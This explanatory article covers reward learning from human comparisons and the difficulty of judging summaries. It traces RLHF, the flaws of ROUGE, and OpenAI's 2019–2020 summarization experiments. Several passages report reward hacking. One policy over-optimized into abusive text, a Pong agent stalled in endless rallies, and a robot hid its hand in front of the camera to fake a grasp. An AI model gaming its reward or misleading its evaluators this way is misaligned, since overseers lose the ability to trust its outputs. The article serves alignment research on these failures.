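# Summarization as a test of alignment methods, and whether judging a text stays easier than writing it

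## Learning from judgments, and what it means for judging to be easier

Summarization means writing a short text that keeps what matters in a longer one. Between 2019 and 2021, researchers at the AI company OpenAI used it to test methods of AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend. They took language models, which learn to write by predicting the next word across huge amounts of text, and trained them further on comparisons, which are human judgments of which of two outputs for the same input is better. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) chose summarization partly because they doubted that anyone could measure the quality of a summary without asking people.

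The method depends on people finding it easier to judge work than to produce it. This difference in difficulty is called the evaluation–generation gap, or in some papers the generation–verification gap. If the gap is wide, people can train a system by choosing between its outputs, even on tasks they would do slowly or badly themselves. But their choices become unreliable if the gap narrows as tasks get harder, and the system then learns their mistakes.

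### A goal without a formula

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behavior to get more of it. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. For a robot that should scramble an egg, nobody knows how to write the reward in terms of the robot's sensors, and a robot trained on a rough formula may earn a high reward without scrambling the egg properly. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, proposed learning the reward from human choices instead, so that programs could be trained on tasks where people can recognize the right behavior but not necessarily demonstrate it.

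Their best-known example is a backflip by Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. No person can demonstrate the flip by moving Hopper's joints, but anyone can see whether it has flipped. The robot begins by moving at random. The software shows a person two clips of its movement, each one to two seconds long, and the person picks the one that looks more like a backflip, or marks the two as equal or impossible to compare. A neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices, and reinforcement learning trains the robot's policy (the model that produces the behavior) to get a high predicted reward. These steps run at the same time, so the person judges better attempts as the robot improves. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, Hopper could flip, land upright and flip again. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), put the robot's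 practice at about 70 simulated hours.

The researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand. It worked, but they found the resulting flip much less elegant than the one learned from judgments. This is a loose test, because the same people supplied the 900 judgments, wrote the competing reward and compared the results. Better evidence comes from standard simulated robotics tasks with a known reward, where contractors new to the system did most of the judging, at three to five seconds a pair. With 700 comparisons, the robots did nearly as well as when trained on the true reward. The method did worse on the arcade game Qbert, where the program trained with human judges never learned to beat the first level. Christiano and colleagues suspected that short clips of Qbert are confusing and hard to evaluate. If so, this was an early case of the method failing because the judging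 was hard.

### From demonstrations to a trained policy

Unlike Hopper, a language model needs human examples to start from, because a judge would have no reason to prefer one random string of words over another. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as researchers apply it to text, therefore starts by training the model to imitate human examples.

The researchers first collect demonstrations, which are outputs written by humans for the model to imitate, and train the model to predict them word by word. But Stiennon and colleagues point out that imitation does not distinguish inventing a fact from picking a different synonym, and that it teaches the model to reproduce careless summaries along with careful ones. So the imitation model writes several summaries of the same text, and labelers (people paid to write demonstrations or make comparisons) choose the better of two.

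Those choices train the reward model. It is usually a copy of the language model in which a new final layer outputs a single number, the score, in place of a prediction of the next word. A rule that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects scores to choices. If summary A has score a and summary B has score b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)).

This is the logistic function of the difference in scores. If A scores 1.5 and B scores 1.0, the difference of 0.5 gives A a 62% chance of being picked, or odds of about 1.65 to 1. The chance would be 50% if the scores were equal and 88% if A led by 2. Training adjusts the scores to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeler's choice. In the example it is 0.47 if the labeler picks A and 0.97 if the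 labeler picks B, so a surprising choice moves the scores more than an expected one. Chess ratings work on the same principle, with the difference between two players' Elo ratings predicting how often one beats the other. Only differences between scores matter, so the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues set it at the average score of the human-written summaries in their dataset.

The rule assumes that every summary has one underlying quality, which labelers perceive with some noise. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, say this assumption is unreasonable when the data comes from many labelers. If half of the labelers prefer brevity and half prefer detail, a terse summary and a full one will each win about half the time, and the reward model will give them equal scores although no labeler thinks they are equal. Labelers also make mistakes,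 so Christiano and colleagues assumed that a judge answers at random 10% of the time. Under that assumption, the predicted probability never exceeds 95%, however large the difference in scores. They still preferred comparisons to numerical grades, because people's comparisons were much more consistent.

In the last step, reinforcement learning trains the policy, now the model that writes the summaries, to earn high scores. The reward for a summary is its score minus a penalty for drifting away from the imitation model:

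reward = score − β × log(p_new / p_old),

where p_new and p_old are the probabilities that the trained policy and the imitation model give to that summary. Stiennon and colleagues used β = 0.05 in their main runs. At that setting a summary loses one point if the new policy is about 500 million times as likely to write it as the old one was. The figure sounds absurd, but over a summary of forty tokens (words or pieces of words) it comes to a factor of only about 1.65 per token. The penalty discourages the policy from settling on one stock answer, and it keeps the summaries close to the sort that the reward model saw in training. The researchers can then collect comparisons of the new summaries and repeat the process.

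The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents the "canonical RLHF pipeline" in this order, alongside methods such as DPO that train the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

 

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) calls Bradley–Terry reward models conventional and describes a newer kind that writes a critique of an output before scoring it.

### The premise

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) turned the approach into a research program. They explicitly assumed that, for many tasks people want to solve, "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior". If so, people can train systems to do things people could not do themselves. Where even judging is too hard for an unaided person, systems trained on simpler tasks could help. In the paper's example, one program writes a fantasy novel and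 a second helps a person judge it by summarizing the plot and checking the prose. Methods for giving reliable feedback on work that people cannot easily judge unaided are called scalable oversight.

They left open what "easier" means. It could refer to labor, effort or the number of insights a task requires, or it could resemble difficulty in computational complexity theory, for which they offered an analogy. Given a map of towns and roads, finding a round trip that visits every town exactly once can take exponential time with the known algorithms, while checking a proposed trip is quick. Most computer scientists believe that many problems are like this, though nobody has proved it. But the analogy makes human judgment look more reliable than it is, because two careful readers can disagree about a summary in a way they can't about whether a trip visits every town.

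Leike and colleagues themselves noted an exception. When the answer is a plain yes or no, judging it takes as much work as producing it, because a person who can tell whether "yes" is right already knows the answer. They thought judging would again be easier if the system also had to explain its answer, since checking an explanation is typically easier than finding one. This works only if readers can spot the errors in the explanation.

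### Four claims in one phrase

"Judging is easier" can mean at least four things, and they can come apart.

Judging can be easier than writing in the sense that it takes less time. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, timed labelers on passages from novels. Reading a passage took about 2.5 minutes, writing a summary took another 4, and comparing two finished summaries took 1.5. Both jobs require reading the passage, so the totals were 6.5 minutes for writing and 4 for comparing. When labelers made three comparisons after a single reading, each comparison took less than 2.5 minutes, including its share of the reading. As the source gets longer, reading takes up most of both jobs, so judging saves a smaller share of the time unless labelers make many judgments after one reading.

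A different claim is that people can judge what they lack the skill to write. Someone who would struggle to summarize a rambling request for advice in two sentences can still notice that one of two summaries has left out the question. This can hold even when judging is slow, as when a referee spends days on a research paper that he or she could never have written. But judging may also require knowledge of the subject, which is separate from skill at writing. A reader who doesn't know immunology can tell which of two summaries of an immunology paper flows better, but perhaps not which one kept the finding that matters. The backflip is a good test of whether people can judge what they can't produce, since no human could have performed it with Hopper's body, but summaries of short, everyday posts are a weak test because most adults can write them.

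The claim about learning is that a model can learn to judge summaries from less data than it needs to learn to write them. A reward model might learn fairly quickly to mark down summaries that omit the poster's question, while a policy has to find the question in any post and phrase it well. Swamy and colleagues propose that this explains why training through a reward model often beats training the policy directly on the same comparisons. That result needs explaining because a reward model cannot add information to the data and may lose some. Even if labelers can compare summaries faster than they can write them, each comparison may teach a model less. Wu and colleagues estimate that a comparison yields less than one bit of information and a demonstration potentially thousands.

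The most demanding claim is that a judge stays accurate when a system is trained to win its approval. A judge may be accurate on ordinary summaries and still fail on those that training has selected for its approval. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* gives an example from a policy that the researchers had trained too hard against the reward model. Given a Reddit post in which a man of 28 asked whether he was too old to take up gymnastics, the policy produced a summary that began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and ended in abuse. In this failure, called over-optimization, the score rises while the real quality falls. Christiano and colleagues had seen it in the video game Pong when they collected judgments only at the start of training. The program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it repeated the same rally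 endlessly.

Anyone can see that the gymnastics summary is bad, so new comparisons can correct the reward model. The problem is worse when the person is fooled. OpenAI reported in 2017 that a robot meant to grasp an object had instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. More judgments from the same camera angle would have rewarded the same trick. The researchers solved this particular problem by adding visual cues that helped the evaluators judge depth, but they had to notice the trick first. Leike and colleagues called the exploitation of flaws in the reward possibly the greatest weakness of their approach.

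Summarizing whole novels is a hard case for the claim about time, because an unaided judge has to read for hours before comparing any summaries. The original 2020 experiment on Reddit data showed that learning from comparisons beat imitation, but that result could not settle the claim about learning, which a 2025 reanalysis of the data tests. OpenAI's first summarization experiment, reported in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), had a problem with its human judges. They gave very good ratings to models that copied whole sentences from the source, perhaps because the judges relied on simple heuristics.

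## ROUGE: what a word-overlap score misses in a summary

Stiennon and colleagues would not have needed labelers if a formula could measure the quality of a summary well enough. The field already had a standard candidate, ROUGE, a family of automatic scores that count the words or word sequences a summary shares with a reference summary (the human-written summary that comes with a dataset). Lin introduced the scores in *ROUGE* (2004) to save labor. Even a simple manual evaluation on the scale of the Document Understanding Conference, a large government-sponsored test of summarization systems, would take more than 3,000 hours. A program can compute ROUGE for thousands of summaries with almost no labor, and it gives the same result every time.

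### Counting shared words

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. Lin defined ROUGE-N as

ROUGE-N = (n-grams that the summary shares with the reference) / (all n-grams in the reference).

ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighboring words. A repeated word earns credit only as many times as it occurs in both texts. The formula measures recall, the share of the reference that the summary recovers. A summary can raise its recall just by getting longer, so later papers usually also compute precision, the share of the summary's own n-grams that appear in the reference, and combine the two:

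F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

ROUGE-L finds the longest common subsequence, the longest list of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that list has L words, the reference has m words and the summary has n, then recall is L/m, precision is L/n, and the same F1 formula combines them.

Suppose the reference is "the dog bit the man". Three candidate summaries get these F1 scores:

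| Candidate | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| the man bit the dog | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| the dog never bit the man | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| a hound sank its teeth into the guy | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.15 |

"The man bit the dog" reverses the meaning of the reference, "the dog bit the man", but gets a perfect ROUGE-1 because it contains the same five words. It also keeps three of the four word pairs ("the dog", "bit the" and "the man"). Its ROUGE-L is lower because only three words, "the", "bit" and "the", appear in the same order in both sentences. Lin illustrates this kind of error with the reference "police killed the gunman". ROUGE-2 gives equal scores to "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police", while ROUGE-L gives 0.75 to the correct version and 0.50 to the reversed one. But ROUGE-L doesn't catch the error in "the dog never bit the man", which is just as false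 and scores 0.91. The only accurate candidate, the one about the hound, gets all of its credit from the word "the".

Extra references ease the problem, since a paraphrase is more likely to match one of several human summaries. Lin's method scores a summary against each reference and takes the highest score. But most of the large datasets that researchers later used for training have only one reference per text.

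### Good enough for ranking systems

Lin checked ROUGE against human scores from three years of the conference. In the 2002 data, judges scored 14 systems on 295 news summaries each, all about 100 words long. The correlation between the systems' average ROUGE scores and their average human scores was 0.98 or 0.99 for ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L (1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none). The correlation was lower in 2001, at 0.76 to 0.87, and much less stable for summaries that covered several documents. On one such task, ROUGE-1 had a correlation of 0.48, which rose to 0.86 when Lin left out very common words such as "the".

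These results make ROUGE look somewhat better than it is. The human judges scored content coverage by checking how much of one human-written summary appeared in the system's summary. Like ROUGE, they were measuring overlap with a reference, although they could recognize a paraphrase. Neither score measured whether the summary was readable or true to the source.

A score that is unreliable on single summaries can still rank systems well, because averaging over many articles reduces random error. Suppose system A's summary deserves 3 points more than system B's on every article, and ROUGE is typically off by 10 points per summary, randomly up or down. On a single article, A gets the higher score only about 58% of the time. Over 295 articles, the errors nearly cancel, and A's average is higher almost every time.

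Random errors would mostly cancel in training too, and would only slow it down. But many of ROUGE's errors are systematic. It underrates paraphrases and overrates strings of words that happen to occur in the reference, whatever they mean. An ordinary system has no particular tendency to produce such strings, but if ROUGE is the reward, reinforcement learning will strengthen any habit that raises the score, including the habit of producing them.

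### Training directly on ROUGE

Paulus, Xiong and Socher ran this experiment at the software company Salesforce (*A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, 2017). An abstractive summary uses new wording, while an extractive one copies sentences from the source. Their main dataset was CNN/DailyMail, about 300,000 news articles with the short highlights the two sites published alongside them.

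They began with a model that imitated the highlights, then continued training it with ROUGE-L as the reward. For each article, the model wrote one summary by taking the most probable word at every step and another by sampling words according to their probabilities. Training made the sampled summary more likely if it had the higher ROUGE-L and less likely if it had the lower. They also trained a version that mixed this reward with continued imitation, because they knew that a model could raise its score on a metric like ROUGE without writing better summaries.

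For 100 test articles, five crowd workers then rated each summary from 1 to 10 without knowing which model had written it. The ROUGE scores here are on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both together | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model with the best ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L wrote the worst summaries by a wide margin. One was about a Formula One race in which Jenson Button's car failed before the start. According to the reference, Lewis Hamilton had out-qualified and finished ahead of Nico Rosberg at every race that season. The model wrote: "Button has out-qualified. Finished ahead of Nico Rosberg at Bahrain. Lewis Hamilton has." It continued in fragments and ended with the single word "And". The summary attached the right words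 to the wrong driver, but ROUGE-1 ignores word order, so it still scored 50.00. The imitation model's summary of the same article scored 41.58. It also made a false statement, about Button and Azerbaijan, but was mostly in complete sentences.

Paulus and colleagues tried ROUGE-2 as the reward as well. The summaries then almost always ran to the maximum length, and often ended abruptly.

People rated the mixed model slightly above the model trained on imitation alone, which is evidence in ROUGE's favor. Imitation kept the mixed model close to normal prose, much as the drift penalty does in RLHF. The gains were only about 0.3 points out of 10, and the paper gives no margins of error, so they may be noise.

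### A reward learned from ratings

Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, measured how well ROUGE agrees with human ratings of individual summaries, then tried to replace it. They used ratings that other researchers had collected on 500 CNN/DailyMail articles. Each article had four summaries from automatic systems and one human reference, and five crowd workers rated each of the 2,500 summaries from −1 to 1. The rank correlation with the average rating was 0.29 for ROUGE-1, 0.26 for ROUGE-2 and 0.27 for ROUGE-L.

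Böhm and colleagues called a summary good if its average human rating was at least 0.5 and it ranked among the top two for its article. By that standard, only 39% of the summaries that ROUGE-1 classed as good were good, and it missed 57% of the good ones. Summaries with the highest possible human rating had about the same average ROUGE-2 as those with lower ratings. This is a serious defect in a training reward because, as Böhm and colleagues point out, a reward mainly has to separate the best summaries from the mediocre and bad ones, while an evaluation metric has to rank summaries across the whole range of quality.

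Looser matching with embeddings did not help much. Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, so a paraphrase can score well. The similarity between a summary's embedding and the reference's correlated with the ratings at only 0.31 to 0.33. This suggests that relying on a single reference is part of the problem, along with counting words.

Their replacement takes the article and the summary as input and needs no reference summary. Google's language model BERT turns both texts into numbers, and a small network on top learns to predict which of two summaries people rated higher, with the same logistic rule that RLHF reward models use. Its scores had a correlation of 0.505 with people's ratings of summaries outside its training data. Networks without BERT, trained on the same ratings, reached at most 0.40, so starting from a pretrained language model made the small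 set of ratings more useful.

The best test of the learned reward used an existing summarizer that picks out sentences and then rephrases them. Böhm and colleagues trained the sentence picker on either ROUGE-L or the learned reward, and three people rated the resulting summaries of 20 articles on a scale of 1 to 3. The version trained on the learned reward averaged 2.20, compared with 1.75 for the version trained on ROUGE-L. Its summary was rated higher for 75% of the articles and lower for 15%. Its ROUGE-1 score was lower, at 39.2 compared with 40.9.

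In another comparison, five people rated summaries of 30 articles from three extractive systems. The ROUGE-1 scores were 41.5, 40.0 and 39.6, and the human ratings ran in the opposite order, at 1.66, 2.27 and 2.52. The system with the learned reward was rated best, but this is weaker evidence for the reward because the systems differed in other ways. For example, that system also received a small bonus for choosing an article's opening sentences, which are often a decent summary of a news story.

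The panels were small, and the learned reward did not eliminate factual errors. In one article, the boxer Manny Pacquiao promised to be on time after Floyd Mayweather had turned up almost two hours late for a workout. An abstractive summary attributed the promise to Mayweather. The mistake probably came from the rephrasing step, which neither reward was used to train.

### Agreement falls as the summaries improve

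Stiennon and colleagues compared ROUGE with their labelers more directly. For pairs of summaries of the same Reddit post, they counted how often the one a labeler chose also had the higher ROUGE score. Random guessing would match the labeler half the time. Both summaries in a pair came from the same model, so a metric could not do well just by giving the better model's summaries higher scores. The table also shows how often labelers chose the longer summary, and how often they agreed with the larger reward model and with another labeler. Model sizes are in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

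| Source of both summaries | ROUGE | Longer summary | Reward model | Another labeler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation model, 1.3 billion | 57.7% | 54.4% | 70.8% | 68.6% |
| Imitation model, 6.7 billion | 56.9% | 56.9% | 69.7% | 70.8% |
| Feedback model, 6.7 billion | 49.9% | 55.8% | 62.3% | 60.4% |

On the imitation models' summaries, ROUGE chose correctly about 57% of the time, hardly better than always choosing the longer summary. On summaries from the model trained with human feedback, it did no better than chance. On news articles, it chose correctly 55.2% of the time, compared with 62.4% for always choosing the longer summary.

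Part of the drop may come from harder comparisons, because two summaries from a good model are often both acceptable. The labelers also seem to have agreed less with each other on these pairs, although the estimate of their agreement has a standard error of almost six points. But the reward model still matched the labelers 62.3% of the time, so the pairs differed in ways a judge could detect. Stiennon and colleagues also tested their reward models on summaries in which they had swapped the roles of the people involved. The larger reward model scored the original higher about 97% of the time.

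A metric like ROUGE can fail just as models improve, partly because it detects large mistakes more easily than small ones. If a weak model's summary misses the topic of a post, it will share few words with the reference and get a low score. Once models reliably find the topic, their summaries differ in who did what, which detail matters most, or whether a small claim is true, and these differences may involve only a word or two.

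ROUGE also falls short because it measures resemblance to a reference summary, which is a fair stand-in for quality only while the reference is better than what the model writes. Labelers preferred the feedback model's summaries to the Reddit references more often than not. A summary that improves on the reference has to differ from it, and ROUGE lowers its score for differing. On Reddit posts, the feedback models had slightly lower ROUGE scores than the imitation models, so here ROUGE failed even to rank systems correctly, which it had done tolerably before.

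References can also be bad. On CNN/DailyMail, labelers gave the first three sentences of an article an average of 6.23 out of 7 and the reference only 5.54. The researchers examined 20 references that had scored at least three points lower than the article's opening sentences. Of these, 13 left out a key point of the article and 10 contained information that was not in it. The references were often written for readers who had already seen the headline, which the dataset leaves out.

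This failure differs from the one in Paulus and colleagues' experiment, because nobody had trained the feedback model on ROUGE. When Stiennon and colleagues did select summaries for high ROUGE, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than when they selected with a reward model.

### How researchers score summaries now

ROUGE is still in use. *Exploring the features used for summary evaluation by Human and GPT* (2025) lists it among the common automatic metrics but notes that it correlates poorly with human judgment. Swamy and colleagues used ROUGE-L as a training reward in a 2025 experiment. ROUGE has also spread to related tasks, such as describing computer code in words. *Prompt-Driven Code Summarization* (2026), a review of research on that task, found that word-overlap scores often correlate weakly with human preferences, even in studies where a language model judges well.

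Newer scores rely on language models. BERTScore compares word embeddings, so "hound" can count as a partial match for "dog". SummaC checks a summary against its source using a model that predicts whether one text follows from another. QuestEval generates questions and checks whether the source and the summary give the same answers. The most flexible method is to have a large language model grade the summary. *LLM-ReSum* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the model the document and the summary and asks it to rate clarity, accuracy, coverage and overall quality from 1 to 5, explaining each rating in a sentence or two.

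Nguyen and colleagues compared 14 automatic metrics and several language-model judges with human ratings of more than 1,500 summaries, in seven datasets that range from short news stories to long legal and scientific texts. ROUGE and similar scores correlated weakly or even negatively with the ratings. The language-model judges did substantially better, especially on the quality of the writing. Nguyen and colleagues then had a model revise its own weak summaries using a judge's comments, and people preferred the revision in 89% of cases. The judge's feedback was therefore useful for improving summaries as well as grading them, at least when there were obvious faults to fix.

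How well these judges agree with people on short texts depends on the prompt, the subject matter and even the numbers on the scale, so no single figure describes it. A common test is SummEval, which has human ratings of 1,600 summaries of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles. *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) had models rate these summaries on a five-point scale that ran from 0 to 4, 1 to 5, 2 to 6 or 3 to 7. Changing only these labels, which a person would hardly notice, affected how well the models' ratings tracked the human ones.

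*Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) collected over 94,000 judgments in which models chose between human-written and machine-written summaries. The models had trouble even when the two summaries shared only some of their wording, and the paper advises against relying on a simple comparison by a language model. The nine judges had only 1 to 12 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the strongest current models. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) tries to measure which summaries are hard to judge, not just average agreement, using 17 models of up to 14 billion parameters. It also uses SummEval, whose summaries come from systems built in 2021 or earlier, so a judge that does well on them may do much worse at choosing between two summaries by a current model.

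## The first language-model experiment, 2019: labelers rewarded copying

People can recognize a good paraphrase that would get a low ROUGE score, but they also take shortcuts. Ziegler and colleagues saw this when they trained a language model on human choices between summaries. Labelers preferred the model's summaries to the human-written references for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. The researchers found these figures worrying because the model mostly copied sentences from the source, and they themselves thought the references were better.

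### From robots to text

A person can judge a simulated backflip by watching it. Ziegler and colleagues argued that real-world goals are usually more complex, so people will need language to specify them, and AI systems will need language to report back so that people can judge their work more accurately. Several proposals for scalable oversight depend on this exchange, including debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge. The researchers did not expect the language models of 2019 to be fully ready for such methods, but they saw learning from preferences about text as a step toward them. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), which announced the work, adds that reward learning allows training to include a criterion such as "don't lie".

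They used the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of that year. Freelancers working through the data company Scale AI read a text and picked the best of four outputs. Offering four at a time spread the cost of reading the text over more outputs. The reward model learned from these choices through an extension of the two-way rule:

P(labeler picks output i) = e^(score of i) / (sum of e^score over all four outputs).

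If one output scores 1 and the other three score 0, the first has a 48% chance of being picked. With two outputs, the formula reduces to the logistic rule.

### Style took 5,000 choices

In the first two tasks, the model continued a short excerpt from a book. Labelers picked the most "positive and happy" continuation in one task and the most "vividly descriptive" in the other. Labelers preferred the model trained on 5,000 choices per task to the original GPT-2 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description. Training on 20,000 choices barely improved on this, with labelers preferring the resulting model to the 5,000-choice one only 52% of the time for happiness and 53% for description.

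Training on human choices also worked better than training on a ready-made score. The researchers trained another model to score highly on a classifier that had learned to recognize positive Amazon reviews, and labelers preferred the model trained on human choices in 77% of cases. Without the penalty for drifting away from ordinary language, training on the classifier's score produced gibberish such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", which the classifier rated 99.97% likely to be positive.

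These tasks were easy to judge. A labeler can tell whether a sentence is cheerful almost as soon as they read it, without checking it against anything. The researchers asked labelers only about style and relied on the drift penalty to keep the text coherent.

### Summaries took 60,000, and the model copied

The researchers collected up to 60,000 labeler choices per dataset for summaries of Reddit posts and CNN/DailyMail articles. Their main model started from the original GPT-2 and learned only from these choices, skipping the usual first stage of imitating reference summaries. They compared it with a model that only imitated the references, a model that imitated them and then learned from labelers, and a baseline that took the first three sentences of the source.

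The table shows the share of summary sentences that appear word for word in the source, and how many of 30 summaries the researchers judged faithful, meaning that the source supported everything in them. The last column shows how often a majority of three labelers preferred the main model, across 1,024 texts. Each cell gives the figure for news first, then Reddit.

| Summaries from | Sentences copied | Faithful, out of 30 | Main model preferred |
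|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 8% / 4% | 6 / 6 | 91% / 96% |
| Imitation | 16% / 3% | 19 / 8 | 80% / 97% |
| Imitation, then labelers' choices | 30% / 6% | 20 / 11 | 74% / 80% |
| Labelers' choices only (main model) | 98% / 71% | 29 / 26 | – |
| Human references | 3% / 1% | – | 84% / 96% |
| First three sentences | 100% / 100% | – | 40% / 45% |

Thirty summaries is a small sample, but the differences in faithfulness between the main model and the others are too large to be due to chance. The models that paraphrased often swapped names or merged sentences that did not belong together. Only 8 of the imitation model's 30 Reddit summaries were free of unsupported claims.

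But the main model did no better than the three-sentence baseline, and may have done worse. The size of any gap is uncertain because results varied between training runs. For Reddit posts, labelers preferred summaries from a version trained on 30,000 choices to those from the version trained on 60,000 in 60% of cases, which the researchers attributed to noise.

Ziegler and colleagues called their models "smart copiers" because the models did not always copy from the start of a text. On news, the main model's summaries began with the article's first three words 78% of the time, but only 1.4% of the time when the article opened with a label such as "Winner:". On Reddit, the rate fell from 28% to 0.2% for posts that opened with a word like "hi" or "okay". The original GPT-2 hardly ever copied such openings either, so the model may not have learned to skip them from the labelers. The researchers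 conceded that they could not show the reward model had learned anything beyond a preference for copying.

### How copying won

The instructions asked for a useful summary that stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own. They told labelers to penalize information that was not in the source, and they did not mention copying.

At the start of training, the labelers saw four summaries by the original GPT-2, most of which contained a false claim. Occasionally a summary included a sentence copied from the source text, which was nearly always true, and labelers tended to pick that summary. The reward model therefore learned to score copied text highly, and reinforcement learning made the policy copy more often.

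Labelers favored copying partly because summaries had to be accurate, but OpenAI also suspected that they were taking a shortcut. To check a paraphrase, a labeler has to understand the passage and decide whether the new wording means the same thing, whereas checking a copied sentence only takes a glance to find the matching words. OpenAI wrote that labelers want to work as fast as possible, and could do so by following the rule "if the summary copies, then select it". The researchers inferred this from the labelers' choices, and did not report timing them or asking how they decided.

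A copied sentence can still mislead. One Reddit user argued that nobody yet knew why some voting machines' totals differed from the reported results, and gave an invented example in which a machine counted 120 votes and officials reported 100. The main model copied the example but left out the "E.g." in front of it, so the made-up numbers read like a real discrepancy. The reference summary began "neither you nor I have any idea what the actual problem is", which was the point of the post. In another case, a viewer had enjoyed the early seasons of a television series but thought it got much worse in the last. The main model copied only the praise. Every sentence in that summary matched the post, but a reader would misunderstand the viewer's opinion.

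### Labelers and researchers disagreed

To measure agreement, two of the researchers answered 100 of the four-way questions that several labelers had already answered. The table shows how often two people picked the same output.

| Who chose | Happy continuations | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two labelers | 38% | 46% |
| A researcher and a labeler | 44% | 38% |
| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |
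| Random choice | 25% | 25% |

Even the researchers disagreed with each other in almost four cases out of ten. Each of the four summaries usually had some defect, and people differed in how they weighed omissions against errors.

If the labelers had been applying the researchers' standard a little carelessly, they should have agreed with the researchers at least as often as with each other. They did for happy continuations, but on Reddit summaries they agreed with each other more often, which suggests that they shared a standard of their own. This evidence is weak because the 38% figure for agreement between labelers and researchers has a margin of error of five points, and elsewhere the paper gives 46% for the same quantity, which would remove the gap.

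Like an average of ROUGE scores, a majority vote cancels only random errors. When labelers share a shortcut, voting makes it win more often. The final evaluation had the same weakness because its labelers came from the same pool as those who had supplied the training data. Ziegler and colleagues called this "perilous." A high score showed that the model had learned what these labelers chose, but not whether they had chosen well.

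In the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, Rohin Shah praised the use of human evaluators as significantly more robust than any automated metric. Both methods had problems with these summaries. The labelers favored faithful summaries that often missed the point. ROUGE-1, an automated metric, ranked the main model below the imitation model on both datasets. Its highest score of the four went to the model that combined imitation with labelers' choices, even though only 11 of that model's 30 Reddit summaries were faithful.

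### What went wrong with the labels

Ziegler and colleagues concluded that poor label quality probably limited their results, and that collecting the labels during training had made them worse. They had collected labels this way because a policy's outputs look less and less like those the reward model learned from as the policy changes. In each run, they kept sending new summaries to labelers and retrained the reward model 19 times. Labelers preferred the resulting models to ones trained on 60,000 choices between the original GPT-2's summaries, by about 65% to 35%.

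Labels had to come back within about half an hour, which left little time to check them. Scale mixed in test questions on which several trusted labelers had agreed, and dropped freelancers who did badly on them. By the time Scale identified a poor labeler, the reward model might already have been trained on some of that person's choices. The test questions used the original GPT-2's outputs, so they became easier to tell apart from real questions as the policy changed. They also could not expose a shortcut that the trusted labelers took too, because those labelers' agreement determined the correct answers.

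Another failure came from a bug, not from the labelers' judgment. While the researchers slept, the bug reversed the sign of the reward in a run meant to produce happy text. It also reversed the sign of the drift penalty, so the output stayed fluent. Labelers had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon produced nothing else. The researchers suggested giving every labeler a way to stop training, like the cord that Toyota's assembly workers can pull to halt the line.

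### Was copying a mistake?

One view is that copying was a sensible way to do the task. Labelers had to penalize false claims, a 2019 language model could not paraphrase reliably, and copying avoided most errors. Later evidence supports this view for news. Stiennon and colleagues, whose team included several of the 2019 researchers, trained their labelers more carefully, and those labelers also preferred an article's opening sentences to its reference summary. The opening sentences led by 0.69 points, and still by 0.14 after adjusting for length. The team reviewed a sample of these judgments and found them reasonable, so the 2019 researchers were probably too hard on their labelers in this case.

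Copying was also a weak but real sign of quality. In pairs of Reddit summaries from an imitation model, the researchers themselves preferred the one that copied more about 62% of the time. The 2020 labelers preferred the one that copied more 58% of the time on that model's summaries, and only 53% of the time on summaries by a model trained with human feedback. A labeler who relied on copying would therefore have done better than chance on poor summaries, but only slightly so on good ones.

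The other view is that labelers were measuring something easier to judge than quality, and the Reddit results fit this view better. In 2019, labelers preferred the first three sentences of a post to its reference summary 97% of the time. Some of those references were very poor, such as one for a long post about a musician that read "Emma music gud yes very love magic". But when Stiennon and colleagues tested simple copying on Reddit posts with their better-trained labelers, it did poorly. A request for advice, unlike a news article, may take several paragraphs to reach the point.

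This weakens the case for treating fast judgments as evidence that judging a summary is much easier than writing one. To decide whether a summary captures the point of a post, a labeler has to read the post and work out its point, which is also much of the work of writing a summary. Looking for copied sentences skips that work, so part of the time saved comes from checking for copying instead of judging whether the summary captures the point.

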